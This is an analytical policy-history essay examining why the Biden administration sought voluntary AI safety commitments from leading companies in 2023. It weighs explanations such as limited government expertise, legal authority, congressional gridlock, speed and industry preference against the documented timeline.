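# Why the Biden administration chose voluntary AI commitments in 2023

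## What the companies promised in July 2023 and how the choice has been explained

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven American companies had promised to test their artificial intelligence (AI) systems for dangers, protect them from theft and help the public recognize AI-generated images and audio. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Together they had built most of the leading generative models, which are programs that produce text, images or computer code on request. The best known was GPT-4, the strongest model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. No statute or contract required the companies to keep their promises. Officials in President Joe Biden's administration called the promises voluntary commitments and presented them as a step toward government action.

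The United States regulates drugs, aircraft and banks by law, so voluntary promises were not an obvious first step for AI. Officials, lawyers, reporters and critics have given quite different reasons for the choice. Judging those reasons requires knowing what the companies agreed to and what else the government could have done.

### The eight commitments

Reporters received a short White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The White House's longer *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments in detail.

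1. The companies will red-team their models, which means trying to make them fail or do harm, with outside experts as well as their own staff. They will look hard at help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, at hacking, at what a model can do with tools or physical equipment, at whether it can copy itself, and at bias.
2. They will set up or join a forum to share safety practices, news of dangerous capabilities and users' attempts to get around safeguards. Governments are to take part where appropriate.
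3. They will protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Only staff who need access should get it, and the companies will watch for insiders who might leak or steal.
4. They will offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. They will build watermarks or other markers of origin into AI-generated audio and images, along with tools for checking whether a given item came from their own system.
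6. They will publish a report with each significant new model, covering what it can and cannot do, suitable and unsuitable uses, the safety tests and the effects on fairness.
7. They will give priority to research on social risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. They will develop AI for large problems such as climate change and cancer, and support the education of students and workers.

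Where a commitment mentions particular models, a scope clause near the top of the text limits it to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text gives GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of what a new model must beat. The limit applies to five of the eight commitments: red-teaming, weights, bounties, watermarks and public reports. On those five points, signing on 21 July committed a company to nothing for the products it was then selling. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), also read the clause as covering only the next generation of models. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out in a note published three days after the announcement (CNAS 2023)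 that a future model merely as good as GPT-4 would also be exempt.

The remaining three have no such limit. Two of them, on social risks and large problems, are worded so loosely that it is hard to picture a company breaking them. An outsider can at least check whether a company has joined a forum. Ee and O'Brien recorded in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched one, the Frontier Model Forum, five days after the announcement, without Amazon, Meta or Inflection.

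Ee and O'Brien also found that the fact sheet promised to let users know when content was AI-generated, but the full text did not extend this commitment to writing. They found nothing on when a bad test result should stop a release, or on when a company may publish a model's weights for anyone to download, as Meta had done and most of the others had not. The law firm WilmerHale's commentary, *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards*, adds that the companies accepted no common set of tests, no required level of detail for their reports and no enforcement mechanism.

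On 12 September 2023 eight more companies joined: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Their text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), has the same eight headings as the July text, but its scope clause compares each new model with the signing company's own best model. Under the July wording, the commitment to test would never have applied to a company that never caught up with GPT-4. The September text also has more qualifiers. For instance, a company need examine the listed dangers only "where relevant" to what its model can do. Apple signed in July 2024, and the White House (2024) counted it as the 16th company.

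### What else the government could have used

A statute is the strongest instrument. Congress can create duties, penalties and an agency to apply them, and it needs no earlier grant of power. Passing a statute takes a majority in the House, in practice sixty votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. In 2023 each party controlled one chamber. Legislators can write a statute with little technical knowledge, since they can leave the details to an agency.

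The agency then needs that knowledge. A federal rule binds companies much as a statute does, but an agency can make rules only where Congress has given it authority. Officials publish a draft, take public comments, answer them and issue a final version, which commonly takes a year or more. A court can strike the rule down if it is poorly reasoned or the agency has exceeded its powers. The NTIA, the Commerce Department's office for telecommunications and internet policy, reflected this limit on agency power when it later advised that the government should require audits of AI models "where authority exists".

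An executive order, a president's written instruction to federal agencies, can be ready in months, but it binds private companies only where a statute already allows it. The AI order Biden signed on 30 October 2023 drew on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that, among other things, lets the president require companies to report on their industrial activity for national defense.

The government is also a very large customer. It can write safety conditions into its contracts without a new law, if it has staff who can draft the conditions and check that sellers meet them. A company that does not want the government's business can ignore the conditions. In July 2023 the White House budget office was drafting guidance on how agencies should develop, buy and use AI.

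The government can apply existing law to AI immediately, without new powers. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, told the Washington AI Network (2024) podcast that laws against discrimination in housing or health care apply whether or not the culprit used AI. Enforcing such laws requires investigators who can prove what a system did. Enforcement also mostly happens after the harm, one case at a time, and gives the government no general right to demand tests before a system is released.

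Promises need none of these legal powers, and the companies supply most of the expertise. Such promises are a form of soft law, which consists of pledges, guidelines and standards that set expectations but that no court will enforce as law. In a statement issued by the think tank ITIF (2023) on the day of the announcement, Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation praised the commitments because people can write and revise soft law much faster than statutes or regulations. But the promises can go no further than the companies will agree to.

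### Five explanations and their tests

Five explanations for the choice come up again and again:

- The government had too little technical capacity, meaning the staff, tools and knowledge to understand and test advanced AI itself.
- The president and the agencies had too little statutory authority, meaning power that Congress had given them in a law.
- Congress was gridlocked and would not pass a bill.
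- The technology was moving too fast for any slower instrument.
- The companies preferred promises to rules, and the administration went along.

If the administration chose voluntary commitments mainly because the government lacked the expertise to regulate, officials should have admitted before July 2023 that they could not say what a good safety test was, the text should leave the design of tests to the companies, and rules should have followed as the government hired experts. The text does leave test design to the companies, and it calls the evaluation of models "an open area of scientific inquiry", but that phrase describes a gap in everyone's knowledge, including the companies'. It would count against this explanation if the administration passed over rules that need little expertise, such as a duty to secure model weights or hand over test results, or if governments kept choosing voluntary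 commitments after they had acquired testers. A later case offers some evidence of the latter. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes an order on AI that President Donald Trump had been due to sign in May 2026, when the Commerce Department had had a body for testing models for more than two years. The order would have set up a voluntary process and disclaimed any mandatory authority, yet the signing still fell through after a few last-minute calls. Trump's aims differed from Biden's, so the comparison is limited.

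If the administration chose voluntary commitments because it lacked legal authority, officials should have looked for a power to compel what the companies promised and found none, and any later binding measures should have relied only on old statutes. A usable power that officials left unused in July 2023 would be evidence against this explanation. The October order may be some evidence of that kind, because it relied on a law that was already 73 years old. How much it weakens the explanation depends on what that law allowed, since requiring a company to report its test results is much less than requiring it to run tests or watermark its images.

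The gridlock explanation is harder to test, because in July 2023 Congress had not yet refused anything. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was planning a comprehensive framework within months. Reporters at the news site Axios (2023) thought it would be incredibly difficult to get a bipartisan bill to Biden's desk, but that was a forecast. If the forecast drove the decision, there should be signs that officials turned to the companies because they had given up on a bill, and the bills should then have stalled for reasons unrelated to the commitments. Evidence against this explanation would be that the White House never pressed for a particular bill, or that the commitments reduced the pressure on Congress to act. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) raised that second possibility on the day of the announcement, saying that the commitments went less far than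 several draft bills and could become an excuse for delay. In that case, the commitments would have caused some of the gridlock. Gridlock also explains only why there was no statute, not why the administration chose promises ahead of an executive order.

The dates are the best test of whether the administration chose voluntary commitments for speed. If it did, officials would have worried about slow procedures before they struck the deal, kept the talks short, and started work on something binding at once. Six weeks before the announcement, Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023) reported that the voluntary effort came partly from concern that the regulatory process might be too slow. The explanation is weaker if an executive order could have arrived about as quickly, or if the promises changed little in the months gained. The scope clause raises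 that second problem, because the most concrete promises didn't apply to any model already on the market. A defender could reply that the next models were the main concern, and that promises signed in July would be in place before their release.

If the administration chose voluntary commitments because the companies preferred them, the terms should resemble what the companies were already doing, omit issues on which they disagreed, and become weaker under lobbying. The same companies should also have resisted binding versions. WilmerHale's lawyers noted that many AI companies already practiced red-teaming, and the commitments don't address publishing model weights, on which Meta and its rivals disagreed. Neither point is strong evidence. Any agreement that needs seven signatures will omit what the signers disagree about, whatever led the government to seek it. Records of what the companies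 asked for, and whether officials changed course as a result, would be better evidence.

A company might welcome both voluntary commitments and binding rules if it helps write them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, supported a licensing regime for highly capable models the day the commitments were announced, PBS reported, but licensing can benefit a large company. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, made a similar complaint about the commitments in Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), saying that established companies can shape such arrangements to their advantage while newcomers have no say.

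These explanations overlap, and officials often gave several at once. In Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023), Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, said the government needed legislation from Congress both to get the experts it lacked and to gain the authority to hold companies to account. He also said the government had to move fast. A fair way to separate the causes is to ask whether the administration would have acted differently if one obstacle were removed and the rest remained.

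### How to weigh what officials said

Zients gave that interview on the day of the announcement, while he was asking Congress for staff and powers, so he had a reason to emphasize that the administration lacked them. More generally, officials who blame missing authority or a stalled Congress shift responsibility to someone else. Admitting that the government did not understand the technology, or that companies talked it into a weak deal, makes the government look bad. Such admissions are therefore more credible than complaints about Congress, though less so when they accompany a request for money.

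In June 2024, while still in office, Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that the government had no legal authority to compel companies to reveal certain information to the public. He was answering a question about where companies got the material in their systems. His answer is evidence about the limits of federal power, but he was not explaining why the White House sought promises in 2023.

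Six months later, in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of an event at the Washington think tank, he instead stressed that the administration had taken a "light touch" and imposed no AI regulation. He had 42 days left in the job and hoped Trump's team would keep the government's new AI Safety Institute, so he had good reason to make the record sound mild. But he said much the same after leaving. In *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), an episode of *The Ezra Klein Show*, he argued that a government should understand what it is doing before it acts, and denied that the companies had asked for the one reporting duty the administration did impose. If restraint was partly a choice, the powers the administration lacked matter less, because it might not have used them. None of the five explanations fully covers that possibility, though the argument from capacity is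 the closest.

People who have left office can speak more freely, but they have reputations to protect and sometimes new employers. Fortune (2026) reported that Elizabeth Kelly, the AI Safety Institute's first director, went to work for Anthropic, one of the original seven signatories. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led the work on the commitments, went to run the AI program at Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children and families, according to the group's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI*. Pirate Wires, a technology publication, looked into 35 former Biden staff who had worked on AI policy and found most of the senior ones at universities and think tanks and some in the industry.

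In a talk called *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a former adviser to the AI Safety Institute recalled that the 2023 negotiations had secured voluntary government access to the newest models before release. The July text doesn't include that promise. It commits the companies to testing by their own staff and outside experts, and to sharing information with governments. Buchanan said in June 2024 that companies had promised the institute early access and that testing would start that summer, so the speaker may well have confused two separate agreements. Where a recollection differs from the 2023 text, the text is the better guide to what the companies promised, but it doesn't explain why the White House settled for it.

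## How much the government knew about advanced AI before mid-2023

Biden's staff had worked on AI for about two years before they met with the companies, but most of that work was about the risks of software used to evaluate people, such as programs that screen job applicants, score tenants or help decide who gets a mortgage. The capacity explanation depends instead on how much they knew about models like GPT-4.

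### Policy before ChatGPT

The administration's first major AI proposal appeared in *Wired* in October 2021. Lander and Nelson (2021), who then led the White House's science office, proposed a "bill of rights" for a world full of AI. Their examples of harm included hiring tools that can reject well-qualified women and health algorithms that underrate kidney disease in African Americans. They suggested that the government could enforce the rights by refusing to buy products that violated them, requiring its contractors to comply, or adopting new laws and regulations.

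The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* came out a year later with much less force, on 4 October 2022, about eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. It lists five protections: safe and effective systems, no discrimination by algorithms, data privacy, notice when an automated system is in use, and a human alternative where appropriate. A legal disclaimer calls the Blueprint "non-binding" and says it is not government policy. In Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the Blueprint, said the goal was to set out protections for people in an increasingly automated society. He preferred the term "automated systems" because what counted as AI in October 2022 could change by November.

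The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023. NIST does not regulate, and it issued the framework as guidance for voluntary use. Congress had ordered the work in a 2020 law, before Biden took office. The framework has four parts, called govern, map, measure and manage. Roughly, an organization decides who is responsible for AI risks, works out what could go wrong in a particular use, finds ways to measure it and acts on the results. NIST did not name a test that a system must pass or specify how much risk is too much.

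These two documents suggest a habit of relying on soft law, which predated the Biden administration. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) point out in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* that in November 2020, under Trump, the White House budget office sent agencies a memo on regulating AI that listed voluntary frameworks among the alternatives to regulation.

But the administration was also writing binding rules. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the Blueprint mentions a proposed health department rule against discrimination by algorithms in clinical decisions. The Federal Trade Commission was exploring rules on commercial surveillance and algorithmic discrimination. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing someone credit, even if they rely on a model that nobody can explain. Each agency was relying on a statute about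 a particular practice or industry. No agency had a statute about AI in general, and the administration published nonbinding advice on that subject. This pattern suggests a lack of legal authority at least as much as a preference for nonbinding measures, though the two are hard to distinguish from outside.

Three days after the Blueprint appeared, the administration also restricted sales to China of the chips used to train advanced AI models. At the CSIS event in December 2024, Buchanan said that he and other officials had recognized how much advanced AI depends on computing power and had taken the argument to the national security adviser and the president. They spent a long time getting the details "as close to right as they could be for a first cut", and the administration refined the rules later. Buchanan wouldn't say whether his colleagues had general-purpose models in mind in 2022,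 but he had written about the importance of computing power before he joined the government.

The chip rules count against the explanation that the government lacked the capacity to regulate AI, because they were binding, technical rules about advanced AI. Chips are easier to regulate than models, since engineers can measure a chip's speed but have no comparable measure of how dangerous a model is. Still, well before ChatGPT, some people in the White House understood how companies build advanced models, and they were willing to issue an imperfect rule and fix it later.

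### What Zients and Buchanan said

Zients made the plainest admission that the government lacked experts when he told Axios that he wanted legislation "to build the capacity to have the experts that we need" as well as to provide new authority. He also wanted a law to "hardwire" the measures to make them last. Bruce Reed said in a separate interview that government would have to do a lot more and that the companies probably knew it.

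Zients did not say that the commitments were voluntary because the government lacked experts. Expertise and authority may also be hard to separate. An agency with no power over AI models has little reason to hire people who can test them, and without those people it will have trouble persuading Congress to give it that power.

Buchanan said at CSIS that the Defense Department, with some help from the intelligence agencies, had paid for the development of nuclear weapons, space technology, radar, the early internet and the early microprocessor. Officials therefore worked closely with the inventors, he said. They came to understand the technology better than many in government now understand frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and they could influence how it developed. Buchanan called AI the first revolutionary technology that the Defense Department had not funded,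 and said that the government had "very little control over what companies put out". He still thought it was wonderful that private industry was paying.

Funding a technology can help the government understand it. A department that pays for a missile writes the specifications, inspects the work and employs engineers who can judge its quality, and it can stop paying. The government did not have this role in GPT-4, which OpenAI developed with private money.

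Buchanan's history needs some qualification, part of which he supplied himself. The government did fund AI research in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, and it still pays for much of the academic research in the field. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), an annual survey from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, shows that federal agencies supplied about three-quarters of the outside research funding of American computer science departments in 2021. Washington was thus helping to pay for the universities where many AI researchers trained, but that funding didn't tell officials what was happening inside the companies where those researchers went to work.

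The Defense Department was also experienced with AI, but mostly with supervised learning, in which a program learns a single task from labeled examples, such as recognizing vehicles in photographs. Buchanan said his colleagues there could rightly say they had been doing AI for a long time, but that this was "not enough" for general-purpose systems. He was explaining a 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, so his remarks are good evidence of what the government didn't understand, but weaker evidence of why the White House settled for voluntary commitments a year and a half earlier.

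### How many experts there were

The government did not know how many AI experts it had. The AI in Government Act of 2020 gave the federal personnel office until July 2022 to create a job category for AI work and estimate how many AI staff each agency needed. Lawrence and colleagues searched the public record in October and November 2022 and found that the office had done neither. GAO, Congress's audit office, later reported that the job category was still missing. According to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue* (2024), the personnel office thought a single category would not suit agencies' different needs and planned a guide to identifying AI jobs instead.

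Lawrence and colleagues checked 45 legal requirements from that law and two of Trump's executive orders. They could verify implementation of fewer than 40 percent. One neglected requirement, which matters a good deal for what happened in 2023, was that agencies with regulatory powers publish plans by May 2021 identifying which statutes let them regulate AI. The researchers found 41 agencies that were probably subject to this requirement, and 36 of them had published nothing by November 2022. The Energy Department did publish a plan, but it had "None" in every section, while the health department identified 11 statutes.

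When advanced AI became urgent in early 2023, most agencies had not publicly worked out what existing law allowed them to do about it. This was also a gap in knowledge, though either lawyers or computer scientists could have filled it. Lawrence and colleagues, who could see only public documents, blame a lack of expertise, staff and committed leadership, along with vague instructions. Biden's appointees may also have felt little urgency about a predecessor's orders.

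Few new AI PhDs went into government. Stanford HAI found that of the people who finished AI doctorates at North American universities in 2021, 65.4 percent (195 people) went into industry, 28.2 percent stayed in academia and 0.7 percent (two people) went into government. The government's share had barely changed in about five years.

The National Science Foundation (NSF, 2024) gave a much larger estimate. Using data from before the executive order of October 2023, it estimated that at least 10,000 federal employees worked with AI or had AI skills. Both figures can be right. The NSF estimate rests on several assumptions and includes people in many occupations, some of them not technical. It could well include someone who uses machine learning to spot fraudulent benefit claims but would not necessarily know how to test whether GPT-4 could help a terrorist.

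The administration then set out to hire more people. Buchanan told the Washington AI Network podcast in June 2024 that a year earlier he would have predicted a struggle, because the companies paid so well, but that the government had since hired hundreds of people in what he called a "tech talent surge". He expected thousands by the end of that year or the next, and said that agencies were turning away good applicants because budgets limited how fast they could grow.

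Official figures from the previous month were lower. IT Brew (2024) reported that agencies had hired at least 150 AI experts by April 2024 and expected to have more than 500 by the end of fiscal year 2025. Those figures left out the Defense Department, which planned to hire about 11,500 over the same period. Buchanan may have included the Defense Department, or technologists of every kind.

Even the lower figures weaken Zients's claim. The government found these people through existing routes such as the US Digital Service, which brings technologists into federal agencies, and without the AI legislation he had called for. More money from Congress would have allowed more hiring, but the administration could have fixed at least some of the July 2023 shortage itself and had not yet seriously tried.

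### What the shortage explains

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, argued in spring 2023 that the government knew too little about AI and should leave it to the companies. In an interview reported by Fortune (2023) in April, he predicted a "clumsy" government response because so few people in government understood the technology. He wanted the industry to try to organize itself first. In May, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation* (Hetzner, 2023) reported that he had proposed on NBC an agreement among the main companies to prevent a "race to the bottom". He doubted that anyone outside the industry could say where the limits should be.

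Schmidt had seen the government's weaknesses firsthand as chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president. He had also run Google, which was about to sign the commitments. There is no sign that the White House got the idea from him, but the July agreement was close to what he had described.

His argument is convincing about testing. Before a regulator can require a company to pass a safety test, someone has to decide what the test is, who may run it and what counts as failing. In mid-2023 the government had no body of specialists to make these decisions for frontier models. So it makes sense that the July text left test design to the companies and that the White House looked to independent experts for some of the red-teaming.

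The government did have relevant expertise in biology. Buchanan said at CSIS that employees of AI companies had told him they knew little about how AI might affect biology and were grateful for help from the Energy and Defense Departments. The companies understood their models, while the government had spent decades studying dangerous organisms. A good test of whether a model could help with biological weapons required both kinds of knowledge. That was a reason for the two sides to work together, though it doesn't settle whether the companies' participation should have been voluntary.

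The argument that the government knew too little to regulate is much less convincing for disclosure rules. A rule could have made each company send the government the results of whatever safety tests it ran on its most powerful models, without officials having to decide which tests were good. The same goes for a duty to report the theft of a model's weights. If anything, a government that knows little about a technology has more reason than usual to require companies to share what they know, because that is one of the easiest ways to learn.

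One practical objection to a reporting rule is that it has to say which models it covers, which takes some technical judgment. Another is that someone has to be able to understand the reports. But the July text had already identified the models roughly by naming current systems for comparison, and the White House had a few competent people who could have started reading the reports.

The administration's later conduct also counts against the idea that it had to understand testing before it could require anything. The October 2023 order compelled companies to hand over safety test results about nine months before the AI Safety Institute's first guidance on testing was due. In a June 2024 interview, Buchanan said the government would base its questions to the companies on that guidance, which was due by the end of July. He also said the government could not require watermarks or more secure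 systems because it lacked the authority, and he did not mention a lack of knowledge.

A better defense of the voluntary approach is that nobody yet knew what a sound test would be. In January 2023, six months before the announcement, NIST noted a "lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" for AI risk. It warned that laboratory results might not match real-world ones, and that people can oversimplify measurements or game them. Buchanan made a similar point on the podcast, saying that engineers know the physics that keeps a suspension bridge standing, but no one has an equally developed theory of what goes on inside a neural network, the kind of program that underlies modern AI. Writing a particular test into law in 2023 might have meant requiring a bad one, and companies would then have had a strong incentive to build models that passed it.

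Uncertainty about which tests work is a good argument against requiring AI models to pass them. It is not really an argument about the government's capacity, because hiring the companies' best researchers would not have resolved the uncertainty. It also does not justify leaving disclosure voluntary. Comparing the results of different companies' tests is an obvious way to find out which tests work, and a regulator can do that only if it sees the results.

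The uncertainty has also lasted. NIST still called the measurement of AI "an emerging field" when describing the later work of its AI testing body, by which time the government had a larger testing staff. Officials who wanted a settled science of testing before requiring anything would have had to wait years, which is hard to reconcile with Zients's insistence that the government move fast.

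## From the May meeting to the July announcement, and the argument from speed

Zients became chief of staff in February 2023, as ChatGPT was rapidly gaining users, and by July the White House had reached an agreement with the companies. The argument that officials chose voluntary commitments for speed depends largely on when each step happened and when they decided to ask for commitments.

### How the agreement came together

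Biden first saw ChatGPT demonstrated in the Oval Office that spring. Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office, described the demonstration about a year later in an interview with *Wired*'s Steven Levy, which Ben's Bites reprinted. Her team chose an old lawsuit between New Jersey and Delaware as the subject because Biden had joked about it when he gave Bruce Springsteen a medal. ChatGPT explained the case as if to a first grader, drafted a legal brief and wrote a song about it in Springsteen's style. The team also generated a picture of Biden's dog behind the presidential desk. Prabhakar said the main change in that period was Biden's "sense of urgency".

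Levy dated the demonstration to March. *From ChatGPT to executive orders* (Diamond, CNN) dated it to early April, and *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, ABC, 2023) also gave April. April is more likely because Diamond was writing less than three months after the event.

By then AI had been a priority in the West Wing for weeks, according to Diamond. Senior officials were meeting about it two or three times a week under the direction of Zients's office. Reed led the government-wide policy work that produced both the commitments and the later executive order, as Common Sense Media noted when it hired him. A chief of staff's office can summon executives and draft orders for the president to sign, but it cannot issue a regulation, so voluntary commitments and an executive order were the natural tools for the people in charge. Biden may also have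 given them the job because he already wanted something quick.

The first known requests to the companies came at the end of April, when Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, met privately with executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies during a security conference in San Francisco. Industry leaders had invited her, a senior official said in FedScoop's *White House cyber adviser raises AI watermarking in private meeting*. She asked whether they would consider watermarking their models' output, being more open about their training data, and sharing what they discovered about safety instead of competing on it. The July commitments included watermarking and the sharing of safety practices, but not openness about training data.

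On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris and nine other officials met the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. McCabe reported in *White House pushes tech CEOs to limit risks of AI* that they talked for more than an hour in the Roosevelt Room. Biden dropped in and told the executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". The summary that the White House (2023) released that day lists three main topics: openness about AI systems, ways to test them, and protection from attackers. Most of the July commitments add detail to these topics.

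Biden heard from the industry's critics later, on 20 June, when he met eight experts from universities and advocacy groups at a San Francisco hotel. The guests included Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, according to news stories collected in the White House's *President Biden Convenes Leading AI Experts and Researchers* (2023). "I have a lot to learn," Biden told them. That morning, *Biden is calling in all the AI bigwigs* (Boak, 2023) described an administration still trying to figure out how to regulate AI. But on the same day a senior official told Diamond that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others would probably announce safety and privacy commitments within a month. The critics could still influence the executive order, but they had arrived late to argue about whether the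 White House should be asking for voluntary commitments at all.

Barack Obama became involved at about the same time. According to the Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months* (2023), he and Biden had discussed AI in 2022, and in June 2023 Biden asked for his help, first by phone and then over lunch. Obama joined conversations with Zients, Reed and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. An aide told Landers and Barr that he also met with AI executives and pressed them on bias, discrimination and national security. A senior official in Obama's office credited him with a "key role" in carrying out the agreement on testing models before release.

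That credit comes from Obama's own staff, and both offices had reason to make his role sound large. By June the White House had been talking to the companies for more than a month, so Obama probably only helped persuade executives to accept an approach others had already chosen. He also discussed regulation with Schumer, which suggests he did not see the promises as a replacement for a law.

Between May and July the group grew from four companies to seven as Amazon, Inflection and Meta joined. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* reported on 21 July that the White House had also consulted foreign governments, including those of Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. Senior executives from all seven companies came to the White House that day.

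### When officials settled on promises

Buchanan told the Washington AI Network in June 2024 that Biden and Harris had brought in the chief executives in May 2023 "to talk about the need for voluntary commitments". He said the administration then worked out the details with the companies, which returned in July. If he remembered correctly, officials had chosen to make the agreement voluntary about a month after Biden saw ChatGPT, before any bargaining over the text.

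He was speaking 13 months after the meeting, and he is not on the official list of participants. He had worked at the White House since 2021 but became special adviser on AI only in June 2023. The White House summary of the meeting doesn't mention voluntary commitments. Officials wrote that they had urged the executives to "take action" and that the executives had agreed to keep talking.

Other evidence supports him, though. Neuberger had asked the companies what they would be willing to do. On the morning of the May meeting, Fortune (2023) reported an "independent commitment" by leading developers to let the public test their systems at DEF CON, a hacker convention, in August. So the White House had already secured one promise of this kind. By early June, Bloomberg Law was reporting that more were coming. Officials probably settled on promises between late April and early June, a period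 that includes Buchanan's date.

An early decision to seek voluntary commitments is somewhat hard to explain by limited legal authority or congressional inaction. On 20 June, a senior official told Diamond that the administration had started an inventory of regulations that might apply to AI and was identifying gaps that new ones should fill. Officials thus seem to have asked companies for commitments before they had finished working out what they could legally require. Schumer introduced his framework for legislation only weeks before the July announcement, so Congress had not yet had much time to legislate.

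Officials may still have expected both obstacles. The White House counsel, Stuart Delery, attended the May meeting, and he would not have needed an inventory to know that no statute covered AI models in general. Such an expectation can influence a decision as much as a finished legal review can, but it is weaker evidence that an obstacle existed.

By 20 June officials were already preparing executive orders and planned to announce them that summer, so they did not choose voluntary commitments instead of an executive order. Senior officials told Diamond that some aspects of AI would need legislation, but that they could and must begin through executive action. The decision in May was mostly about what to do first, and speed is an obvious reason to start with the easiest step.

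### The case for moving fast

Zients made the argument most fully in his June interview with Diamond. He said the government could not take years to understand or regulate AI, and that "you've got to measure time in weeks". If officials acted too slowly, he said, the technology would have "leapfrogged" their action by the time it took effect.

Zients attributed the instruction to Biden. "We can't move at a normal government pace," he recalled the president telling him, in an interview that Fortune published on the day Biden signed the October order. "We have to move as fast, if not faster than the technology itself." NBC News printed a slightly different version from Zients that week, in which Biden also ruled out the normal pace of the private sector. Neither version is likely to be word for word, and Zients didn't date the conversation. But he had made much the same argument in June, so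 he didn't come up with it in October to explain the July agreement. Buchanan also remembered Biden and Zients saying "very early on" that government speed would leave them "in the dust".

However, a White House official told Landers and Barr that Biden had instructed his advisers to take the time they needed over AI policy because it was so important. The same article quotes Zients saying that Biden told his team to move fast. Both can be true if Biden wanted a quick start and a carefully prepared executive order, and the administration did produce a short agreement in July and a very long order in October.

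The administration hurried because it believed Washington had acted too late on social media. Biden told reporters in San Francisco that social media had shown how much damage a powerful technology can do without safeguards, according to news stories that the White House collected. He thought the delay had contributed to mental health problems among young people. On the day of the July announcement, Zients told Axios that one lesson was to move fast, because "we cannot chase this technology".

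The experience with social media is a good reason to act early but a poor reason to rely on promises. In early April 2023, at a meeting with his science advisers, Biden was still asking Congress to limit the personal data that technology companies collect and to ban advertising targeted at children, according to a White House transcript. He thought a law was still missing after nearly two decades of social media. FedScoop's report on the July announcement noted growing skepticism about using voluntary measures to rein in large technology companies. If officials had applied the lesson of social media strictly, they would have pushed for binding rules while the industry was young and most of the leading companies were, as Diamond noted, calling for regulation.

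Castro and Omaar preferred soft law because it is quick to revise as well as to write, and they wanted the administration to keep fine-tuning the commitments as the technology and its risks changed. Zients, who saw the commitments as a fast way to start, was calling for legislation that same day. Castro and Omaar instead urged the administration to persuade its allies, especially the European Union, to follow its lead and avoid "heavy-handed regulations" such as the EU's proposed AI Act.

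There is some evidence that the text was easy to revise. The White House had a new version, with a different scope clause, ready for eight more companies 53 days after the first announcement. A federal agency could not normally amend a regulation that fast, although a statute can also be flexible if it lets an agency update the details. The September revision also shows a weakness of soft law. The new wording applied to the eight new signatories but not to the first seven companies, whereas an amendment to a regulation applies to every company the regulation covers.

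### What the dates show

The main intervals are easy to count.

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Chief executives' meeting, 4 May 2023 | 155 |
| Chief executives' meeting, 4 May 2023 | First commitments, 21 July 2023 | 78 |
| First commitments, 21 July 2023 | Executive order, 30 October 2023 | 101 |
| Executive order, 30 October 2023 | Proposed Commerce Department reporting rule, September 2024 | More than 300 |

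Seventy-eight days is fast for an agreement among seven competing companies, with foreign governments consulted along the way. The White House had taken about twice as long to get from ChatGPT's release to the May meeting, so it was partly responsible for the hurry. People who had advised the White House told Diamond they had worried that it was not giving AI policy enough attention.

The commitments also came well before the order. By 20 June officials were already promising executive orders, and on 21 July they told NPR, whose story Michigan Public carried, that executive actions would follow in the coming weeks. In August Prabhakar said they were speeding up the work, according to CyberScoop's *White House is fast-tracking executive order on artificial intelligence*. Biden signed the order on 30 October, 132 days after Diamond's report. The best evidence for the speed explanation is that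 the order was not ready in July, even with the president's attention and a staff in a hurry.

The order took so long partly because of its size, which weakens the argument from speed. It ran to about 20,000 words and covered fraud, civil rights, workers and intellectual property as well as safety. Prabhakar told Levy that the administration had "deliberately" dealt with a broad set of risks. A two-page order requiring developers to report their safety tests might have been ready much sooner. Officials would still have had to settle which statute supported it, as they did for the October order. The 101 days between the promises and the order the White House chose to write therefore don't show how quickly it could have issued a binding measure.

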